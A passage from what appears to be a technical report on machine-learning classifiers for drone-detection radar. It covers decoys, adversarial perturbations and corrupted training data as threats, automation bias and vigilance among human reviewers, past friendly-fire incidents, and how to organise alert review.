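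A drone radar could have the same problem. At a new site, harmless tracks are plentiful and drone flights are expensive, so a team may be tempted to retrain the classifier on a week of harmless tracks alone. The site's clutter and noise would then appear in the training data only with harmless objects, and the classifier could learn to treat them as evidence against a drone. False alarms would fall, which would look like success, but the classifier would also miss more drones without the team noticing. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on radar tracks. As a simple precaution, the team should fly several drone models at the site during the same week, leave one out of the retraining data, and compare how often the classifier recognises it before and after retraining.

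## Decoys and deliberate deception

Unlike weather or bird migration, an opponent can seek out a classifier's weaknesses. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of drones in each of nine flight conditions and 60% in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, it catches about 94% overall. If an opponent discovers the tenth condition and flies only in that one, the classifier catches 60%, although neither the radar nor the model has changed. An opponent can also make the false-alarm rate unreliable by sending decoys, which lets the opponent control how many false alarms the crew gets and when.

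In Ukraine, performance figures go out of date within months. Bondar (2026) describes how Russia adapts its version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone in weeks rather than years. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine had learned to shoot down 90–95% of ordinary Shaheds. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine began to shoot down fewer drones. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet-powered drones and 91% of the slower drones and decoys, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Slow interceptors caused much of this drop, so it doesn't measure how well classifiers performed. But a classifier trained only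 on drones flying at 200 kilometres an hour would also have had no examples of drones flying at 800.

Deception can take several forms, which call for different defences:

| Form | What the opponent does | Intended error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical decoy | Sends an object that resembles a target | False alarm | A cheap lookalike |
| Disguised target | Makes a real target resemble something harmless | Miss | Some idea of what the defender ignores |
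| Corrupted training data | Influences the examples or labels a model learns from | Either, after retraining | Influence over what the defender records, or access to its files |
| Altered input | Makes a calculated change to a signal or image | Either | Knowledge of the model or a similar one, and a way to deliver the change |

A good disguise may fool both a person and a model, but when an input has been altered to exploit a weakness in the model, a person may still recognise the object easily.

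### Decoys over Ukraine

Decoys are the form of deception with the strongest public evidence. *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2024, describes Operation False Target, a Russian plan to surround a few highly destructive drones with many cheap unarmed ones. At that time decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. The share had fallen to about 40% by October 2025, according to a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports 2,066 decoys among 5,131 launches that month, which is also about 40%.

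The Associated Press found that neither radar nor electronics experts could distinguish armed drones from decoys. The label "drone" is correct for both, so a decoy is a false alarm only if a site defines its target as an armed drone. Even that distinction is unclear, because a spokesman warned that decoys can also carry explosives.

Defenders have good reason to fire at suspected decoys. With 60% of drones armed, the odds that a given drone is armed are 1.5 to 1. Suppose that letting an armed drone through is 50 times as bad as wasting an interceptor. By the earlier threshold formula, a crew should hold fire only if the odds fall below 1 to 50. The evidence would therefore have to be at least 75 times as likely to come from a decoy as from an armed drone, so weak sensor evidence that a drone is a decoy can't justify ignoring the track.

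Decoys are much cheaper than the drones they imitate. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices one common decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, so one attack drone costs about as much as 20 decoys. According to UA.News' *Defense forces have neutralized more than 2,200 Russian drones*, Russia launched 2,597 attack drones and decoys in one week of October 2026 and sends the two together to confuse and overwhelm the defence. If 30 drones come within range of one camera in five minutes and each check takes 30 seconds, the operator can examine only ten of them.

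Some deception makes a real target look more important than it is. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes attack drones fitted with dummy missiles. A Ukrainian adviser expected interceptor units from several branches to go after the same drone.

Ukraine and the United States use decoys as well. UNIAN's *Дальнобойные атаки ВСУ стали успешней* cites an analyst who says Ukrainian decoys have helped overload Russia's short-range air defences, whose crews have limited means of identifying targets by sight. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports wreckage showing that American forces have used air-launched decoys over Iran. None of these accounts attributes a wasted shot to a machine-learning classifier.

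### Lookalikes in peacetime

After the bird alerts in Poland and Lithuania in September 2026, General Tomasz Drewniak, a former inspector of the Polish Air Force, argued that Russia could cause similar alerts on purpose. He told Interia (2026) that a balloon or uncrewed aircraft that flew like an attack drone could draw NATO forces to a harmless object. He thought the wider purpose would be to persuade citizens that their state is too weak to defend them.

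Drewniak described what Russia could do but gave no evidence that it had done so. Sir John Stringer, NATO's deputy commander in Europe, has said Vladimir Putin would like to provoke the alliance into an "overreaction" (Boston 25 News' *Senior NATO commander warns Putin is becoming more cavalier*). That fits the motive Drewniak described, but Stringer was not discussing radar lookalikes.

Suppose an airport's error budget allows one needless closure a month, and an opponent uses drone lookalikes to cause one a week. The airport can keep closing, which lets the opponent disrupt it with little effort, or raise its alert threshold, which makes it more likely to miss a real drone. Confirming each alert with a camera before closing helps, because flights continue during the check and the lookalike causes little disruption.

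### How realistic are altered inputs?

Researchers call a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model err an adversarial perturbation. If f is the classifier, x the original input and r the change, then

$$f(x+r) \neq f(x), \qquad \lVert r \rVert < \varepsilon$$

where ε limits the size of the change. Published success rates depend heavily on what the attacker knows, and on whether the attacker changes a stored image or a physical object.

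In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) varied how much the attacker knew about a simple classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
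| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Everything, including the learned weights | 8% |

Secrecy helped surprisingly little, since an attacker who knew nothing still cut accuracy by 55 percentage points. The test favoured the attacker, who could change every pixel and trained on images from a very uniform collection. A foreign radar's data would be harder to match. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) comes closer to that situation by simulating attackers who have only synthetic radar images. Their attacks on models trained on real images succeeded 26% to 35% of the time.

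A change that fools a classifier in a stored radar image may not work in a real radar echo. According to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) recognition, and earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. An attacker seldom controls that angle.

In an outdoor trial with a camera drone, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patterns designed, with full knowledge of each model, to stop three models from detecting a Jeep. The patterns cut detection almost to zero when inserted digitally, but when printed and placed on the Jeep, they stopped working once the drone had climbed and the vehicle looked small in the picture. Zhang and colleagues add that even an attack with a 99% success rate would let the model identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video at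 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame, which seems optimistic because the same pattern appears in every frame.

The study concludes that attacks of this kind pose less risk to US military systems than the academic literature implies, and that simpler concealment is often cheaper and more effective. On the public evidence, this seems right for SAR, though secret military trials might have gone further. The conclusion doesn't extend to decoys, which the study left for future work. An opponent who breaks into the computer network can alter the data directly, so the change doesn't have to survive in a radar echo. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes such attacks as often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker has access.

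### Training data and learned site patterns

An opponent can influence training data without entering the defender's network. In missile defence, the opponent controls what the defender observes during tests, according to *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018). The recordings may be accurate and correctly labelled, yet show only what the opponent wanted the defender to learn. The paper raises this as a possibility but does not test it.

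If a team retrains a drone radar's model on the radar's own tracks and labels every unexplained track harmless, an opponent's unrecognized flights can make the next version of the model less likely to flag similar flights.

Even when nobody has corrupted the data, an opponent can exploit the patterns a system has learned about a site. The system may, for instance, require a higher score along a motorway to avoid false alarms from cars. In the earlier example, a track that scored 0.999 had a 20% probability of being a drone. If drones were ten times rarer along the motorway in past data, a track with the same score there has a 2.4% probability of being one. That estimate may be right for hobby flights, but an opponent who notices that the site rarely reacts there has a reason to fly that route, and the old base rate then no longer applies.

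The site can limit how much a location lowers the odds. If the limit were a factor of three instead of ten, the probability along the motorway would be 7.7%. The crew would get more false alarms from cars, but the model would be harder to exploit. It also helps to check a few randomly chosen low-ranked tracks with a camera, because an opponent can't predict which ones the crew will examine.

### What the defences cost

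Combining sensors that measure different physical properties makes deception harder, because a lookalike has to imitate several properties at once. A pattern that confuses a camera model should have no effect on a radar. The protection is weaker against good decoys. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all* reports that Russian decoys look and sound like real Shaheds, so they may fool both a camera and a microphone. Bad weather adds to the problem in Ukraine because, as Moskalenko describes, interceptor crews must see a target before they can hit it.

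How well a disguise works depends partly on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose three sensors each miss 10% of targets independently, and the system alerts when at least two detect a target. The system misses 2.8% of targets. If a disguise defeats one sensor completely, the other two must both detect the target, and the system misses 19%, almost twice as many as either working sensor would alone. Alerting when any one sensor detects a target would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

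Zhang and colleagues also warn against discarding old evidence when sensors disagree. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software changed her classification at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her track history each time, so it couldn't predict her path. This failure was accidental, but an adversary could use a confusing object to cause the same one deliberately. A surveillance system should keep a track's history when the track's label changes.

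**Training on altered inputs** gave only a small gain in Goodwin and colleagues' simulated SAR images of four simple shapes. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest change that fooled the model, relative to the input:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\lVert r(x)\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The training raised this score from 0.0201 to 0.0213, a gain about as large as the stated uncertainty of ±0.0011. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.6% to 87.1%, which means about a quarter more errors. When the network was also trained to give similar objects similar internal descriptions, the score rose to 0.0224 and most of the lost accuracy returned, though the uncertainty was larger. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, a review by Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), reports that newer methods achieve more but need more memory, computing time and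 training.

Retraining works better once the defender knows what the opponent is doing. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one kind of interference cut a SAR model's detection score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on examples of that interference restored the score to 56%. Decoys cause false alarms, which expose them and supply such examples, but a successful disguise causes a miss, so the defender may never learn that there is anything to retrain on.

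Controlling data sources starts with ordinary computer security, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks of this kind. A team should also record where each training example came from, keep unexplained tracks out of the "harmless" class until someone has checked a sample, and test every new version of the classifier on supervised flights that never enter the training data. These checks delay updates, which is a real drawback against an opponent who changes drones within weeks.

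**Not acting automatically on a model's output** limits the harm when the model is fooled. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the system and process around a model can be an effective defence. Drewniak describes such a process for air defence, in which a camera or a pilot checks a radar contact before anyone decides to shoot, because nobody can identify the contact with complete certainty. He says a missile fired on the radar signal alone might hit a flock of a hundred storks.

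A fast target may leave too little time for a camera check, which takes 30 seconds. A drone flying straight in at 200 kilometres an hour crosses Gamekeeper's 7.5-kilometre range in 135 seconds, but one flying at 800 kilometres an hour crosses it in 34. Larger air-defence radars give more warning. When time is short, operators can reasonably turn a camera or send people to shelter based on a single sensor's label, but they should wait for a different kind of evidence before firing a weapon or closing an airport.

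## How well people catch a classifier's errors

A camera check protects against decoys and ordinary mistakes only if the person looking at the image notices when the classifier is wrong. People notice many of these errors, but they notice fewer when real targets are rare, when most earlier alarms were false, when they already know the classifier's answer, or when they are late in a long watch.

### Accepting a wrong label

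Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds, after the participant answered, a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

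Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

These rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, where guessing would have scored 50%. Taking advice can be sensible for people who can barely do a task themselves, so the study is better evidence of what makes people defer to a machine than of how often they defer when they shouldn't.

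Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured wrongful deference directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
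|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Even the last row understates the effect, because only participants whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11% of their right answers and members of the public to abandon about 35%.

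The gap between cadets and the public remained after adjustment for practice accuracy, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets all attended one American academy, received course credit and took the test three years after the public did, so the study can't show that military training caused the gap.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates distrust. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is about the number in which 702 people would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change.

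Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the subjects were cadets rather than radar operators, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. Those errors may matter more on a surveillance radar, because a drone labelled "bird" produces no alert for the operator to question.

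Experience doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. People also made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. Improving a classifier may therefore reduce its errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

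Combat-identification aids query a target's transponder and identify the target as a friend if it replies. A target that doesn't reply remains "unknown", because it could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested 24 people on a simulated version of this task. Participants matched their decisions to the aid's reliability better when they were told how reliable it was.

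### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, Allied radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for the blips of German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, they were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. The aim, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, was to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators.

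In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a six-inch pointer for two hours as it moved in small, regular steps. They had to report double steps, which occurred 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that, so most of the decline came early.

A track classifier takes over this kind of search, but the operator still has to wait a long time for an alert that matters. If a site gets one drone a week, an operator who works 40 hours a week will be on duty for a real drone about once a month.

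People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

Some of this increase is a reasonable response to rarity. Suppose the evidence in an image follows a normal distribution with the same spread for targets and other objects, and the averages are d′ standard deviations apart. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should answer "target" when the evidence exceeds

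$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where π is the share of images with a target and the scale starts at the average for other objects. A person who misses 7% when π is one half would, by this rule, miss about half the targets when π is 1%. The volunteers missed fewer than that. But the rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a reviewer at a site where a miss is 500 times as bad should require less evidence, not more.

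The classifier also changes how rare targets are for the reviewer. In the earlier example with two drones an hour, about 19% of alerts are real drones, so a reviewer who sees only alerts has a much easier task than one who searches all 8,002 tracks. At the site with one drone a week and 1,344 false alarms, fewer than 0.1% of alerts are real, so drones are rarer among the alerts than tools were in the hardest luggage test.

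### When most alarms are false

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, an effect often called "cry wolf". Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students respond to alarms while they worked on another task. Most students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were real, so when a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. At a site where 19% of drone alerts were real, a crew that responded the same way would check about one in five. If the crew could not tell which alerts were more likely to be real, it would also ignore about four of every five drones that the classifier had found.

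Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned working air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Of these, 45% were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the real ones or responded more slowly. They often redirected aircraft before the alert came.

Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft's positions and heights, but a drone-radar crew that sees only the word "drone" and a score has no such grounds for dismissing one. The results may also differ because of the controllers' training, or because a much higher share of their alerts were real than is usual for a drone radar.

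### What three inquiries found

Three official inquiries into mistaken shootings show how these weaknesses combine under pressure, though none attributes the error to a modern machine-learning classifier. The table lists the evidence, the label and what the crew believed separately.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor evidence | An aircraft climbing steadily, with a transponder code of a kind that airliners use | An aircraft descending, with no transponder reply | Returning jets, with unreliable transponder and data-link information |
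| Label in the system | "Unidentified, assumed hostile", then "F-14", which an operator supplied | Anti-radiation missile, which the software supplied | "Unknown" instead of "friendly" |
| Crew's belief | A fighter was descending to attack | A missile was coming toward them | Anti-ship cruise missiles were approaching |

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

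The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. An operator had picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code appeared only briefly at the start of the flight. The operator had apparently left the query aimed at the airfield after the airliner moved away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

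A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress misperceives information that doesn't fit the story they expect. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and had less than a minute to make his final decision.

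Two senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings.

The ship's Aegis combat system measured the aircraft's height correctly, but Crowe wrote in the official report that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore misread good sensor data. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, which the official report contradicts.

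On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's software had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria for that label were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them.

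The crew queried the jet's transponder and got no reply, probably because its power supply had failed. This did little to independently confirm the label, because the software had already used the lack of a reply to assign it. With about a minute to decide, they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed.

The crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The organisation had trained people to rely on the label, so it would be misleading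 to treat the error as one crew's personal bias.

In April 2003 a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as combined failures of machines and people, and say that a practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made them more likely.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea in December 2024, a few hours after the carrier's jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's system for querying transponders had been failing on and off, but the people on watch did not know that it wasn't working that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also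 lost its data link for about three hours that evening, and that observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

An unnoticed fault in identification equipment can make weak evidence look strong. If enemy missiles never reply to an identification signal and friendly jets fail to reply 1% of the time, a missile is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly jet. If the equipment also misses 20% of friendly replies, a missile is only about five times as likely to appear silent. Software and crew will both overestimate the danger if neither has information about the fault.

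The inquiry concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little training with the rest of the strike group among the causes.

On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members ejected. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert during an Iranian drone attack and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, and that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot then shot down all three. On 4 December 2026 friendly fire brought down an American F-16 near Iran, according to a US Central Command statement in Aviation Week's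 *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*. Neither account is detailed enough to separate what the sensors showed from how people or software labelled it.

### Why people and classifiers make the same mistakes

It is tempting to multiply error rates. If a classifier misses 5% of drones and a person who examines the same tracks misses 10%, then together they should miss only 0.5%. This is true only if their errors are independent. If p_c and p_h are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the chance that both miss a drone is

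$$P_{both} = p_c\,p_h + \rho\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Out of 1,000 drones, the classifier misses 50. The number that the person catches falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Classifier's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 6 |

The person's errors can be correlated with the classifier's even if the person never sees its label, because some tracks are hard for both. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drones return only faint echoes. The classifier misses 41 of these and nine of the rest, while the person misses 73 of the faint drones and 27 of the rest. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss about 30 drones. The person therefore catches only about 20 of the classifier's 50 misses, because most of those are faint drones, which the person also usually misses.

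Seeing the label first can reduce the benefit further. If reviewers gave up correct answers at the rates estimated above from the aircraft-identification task, they would catch about 18 of the 50 misses at the cadets' rate and 13 at the public's. These figures are too high for a working radar, where nobody rechecks most drones labelled as birds.

Shared errors also weaken the check on false alarms. In the earlier camera example, the person watching the camera wrongly confirmed 2% of harmless objects, and the check raised the share of alerts that were real from 19% to 92%. Suppose the 2% came from a test on ordinary birds, but 80% of the classifier's false alarms are distant gulls gliding on stiff wings, and the person mistakes half of those for drones. The person then wrongly confirms about 40% of false alarms, and only 36% of confirmed alerts are real. A reviewer's error rate is much more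 informative when it is measured on objects the classifier got wrong.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they rely on one another. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If four people each had an independent 10% chance of making this error, all four would make it once in 10,000 cases, but if three of them repeated what the fourth said, all four would make it once in ten.

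### When people do catch errors

People are better at catching errors when they have information that the machine didn't use. NATO pilots who flew out to check the Lithuanian radar contact could see that it was birds. The British inquiry into the Tornado thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft, even without a transponder reply.

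A separate team with the same data can also help if it has not adopted the first team's explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* notes that the crew of at least one other American ship near the Vincennes had the same information about the airliner and interpreted it correctly.

Skill at the task also seems to offer some protection. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly later switched their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The more skilled participants could compare the advice with their own judgment of the image. These figures again include switches that improved the answer.

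Catching an error doesn't always prevent harm. As the Gettysburg was firing, a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the system had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes afterward, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The ship had fired its second missile within about a minute of the first.

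## Organising human review

A review procedure should give the analyst evidence the classifier didn't use and enough time to weigh it. The steps are to rank the alerts, show the evidence, get readings from a second sensor, record a judgement, and then escalate or close the track. At a small site, one person may do all of this and also steer the camera.

### From alert to decision

The simplest queue is first come, first served. It needs no tuning, but a drone near the fence may wait behind a gull on the horizon. Ranking by probability puts the most likely drones first but ignores how soon each could arrive. Suppose one track has a 20% probability of being a drone and could reach the base in ten minutes, another has a 5% probability and could arrive in four, and each review takes three minutes. If the analyst starts with the 20% track, the second review ends two minutes too late. If the analyst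 starts with the other, both reviews end in time. A site should therefore rank by deadline while the crew can keep up, and drop the least probable tracks when it can't.

The display should show the path, height, speed, spectrogram and any camera picture, along with track breaks and sensor faults. The watch team on the USS Gettysburg, for example, didn't know that the ship's transponder equipment was failing. More evidence takes longer to read, so the display should show the path and picture first and the rest on a click.

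It is harder to decide whether the analyst should see the classifier's label before forming a view. Showing it first saves time, but hiding it produces a more independent opinion. Hiding it is only a partial safeguard. In the aircraft-identification experiments, participants also answered before receiving advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. The software should store the analyst's first answer and ask for a reason if it is changed. Hiding the label also doesn't work if the queue contains only alerts, because the analyst then knows that the classifier called every track a drone. Mixing five dismissed tracks with every ten alerts would hide the label but increase the work by half. The analyst should probably judge first when the crew has minutes, but the label should appear with the evidence when there are only seconds.

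The camera can turn to every alert automatically, which saves time, or only when the analyst asks, which keeps it free for doubtful tracks. At Tower 22, the camera was following a friendly drone when the attacking drone appeared, so a site also needs a rule for when to interrupt the camera. The camera operator needs the object's position but not the radar's label. The operator should report "I see a bird" and "I see nothing" as separate answers, since fog or a small pointing error can hide a drone.

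A form with two answers, "drone" and "not a drone", is quick to fill in, and the results are easy to count. A third answer, "can't tell", keeps guesses out of the records but lets a tired analyst avoid a difficult decision. It seems worth including if tracks marked this way stay open for further review. The record should also give the time of the decision and the evidence for it.

When analysts escalate a track, they should pass on the evidence as well as the conclusion. "Drone confirmed" is quicker to say than "60 metres up, steady course, rotor lines, no camera view", but it encourages others to repeat the claim without checking it, as may have happened on the Vincennes. A track that doesn't merit escalation can be closed permanently or provisionally. A provisionally closed track reopens if its score rises. This leads to some repeat reviews but suits faint drones, because the evidence for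 them builds slowly.

### When birds triple the alerts

In the running example, 8,000 harmless tracks and two drones an hour produce about ten alerts, eight of them false. A glance through the camera takes 30 seconds, but the full procedure may take three minutes. At that rate, one analyst spends 30 minutes of each hour checking ten alerts. If migrating birds triple the false alerts to 24, the total rises to 26, which takes 78 minutes to check. The analyst can check only 20 an hour, so the queue grows by six. After one hour, a new alert waits about 18 minutes, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses Gamekeeper's 7.5-kilometre range in just over eight minutes.

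Delays start well before that point, because alerts bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time s, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{u}{2(1-u)}\,s$$

where u is the share of the hour the analyst is busy. At ten alerts an hour the wait is 1.5 minutes. At 18 it is 13.5 minutes, although the analyst still has six spare minutes in the hour.

The table compares the possible responses, assuming that a higher threshold removes two thirds of the false alerts and a tenth of the real ones, that the 16 extra alerts come from four flocks, and that software can recognise and close those 16 alerts.

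| Response | Reviews per hour | Analyst time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26 | 78 of 60 minutes | The queue grows |
| A second analyst | 26 | 78 of 120 minutes | Cost |
| A higher threshold | About 10 | 29 of 60 minutes | More missed drones |
| One review per flock | 14 | 42 of 60 minutes | A drone beside a flock may be closed with it |
| Automatic closure, auditing one in four | 14 | 42 of 60 minutes | Errors come to light too late |

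A second analyst cuts the average wait to about a minute without losing any drone alerts. But staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and sickness. The higher threshold would lose one real alert every five hours. Grouping a flock's tracks has smaller drawbacks than either, provided that the software splits off any track that leaves the flock or holds a steadier course.

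Automatic closure is the riskiest choice, because an audit finds a wrongly closed alert only after the drone has flown past. Auditing one in four closures gives 96 checks a day. If none of the 96 alerts is a drone, up to about 3% of all closed alerts could still be drones at 95% confidence, or about 12 a day. A site should probably group alerts first, then call in a second analyst, and raise the threshold only if the queue still grows.

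### Looking for drones the classifier dismissed

Analysts who review only alerts never find the targets that raised none, so someone also has to examine tracks that the classifier dismissed. A purely random sample of those tracks finds very little. If two drones appear every hour and the classifier misses 5% of them, about 2.4 of the 192,000 tracks it dismisses each day are drones. An analyst who spent an hour a day checking 20 of those tracks at random would find a drone about once every 11 years.

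The sample should therefore favour suspicious tracks. Suppose half the missed drones are among the 1% of tracks that scored just below the threshold. Checking 20 of those a day would find one about every 80 days. To estimate the total number of misses M from an uneven sample, engineers weight each group g by how thinly they sampled it:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{n_g}\,m_g$$

Here N is the number of dismissed tracks in the group, n is the number checked and m is the number of drones found. After 80 days, finding one drone among 1,600 checked tracks would give an estimate of 96 missed drones, with a very wide margin of error. A few checks should remain random because some drones score close to zero.

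Comparing the system's alerts with another sensor's detections can provide an estimate of the miss rate sooner. If a radio receiver picked up 40 drones within the radar's coverage over a season and the system alerted to 34 of them, it missed 15% of those drones. This comparison leaves out drones that fly in radio silence, which may be the more dangerous ones. Some dismissed tracks also need a camera check while the object is still in view, because the stored radar track may not be enough to identify it later.

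### Displays, shifts and feedback

The display should show the probability corrected for the site's base rate instead of the raw score. Because that base rate may be wrong by a factor of ten, a few broad bands convey this uncertainty better than a percentage with decimals.

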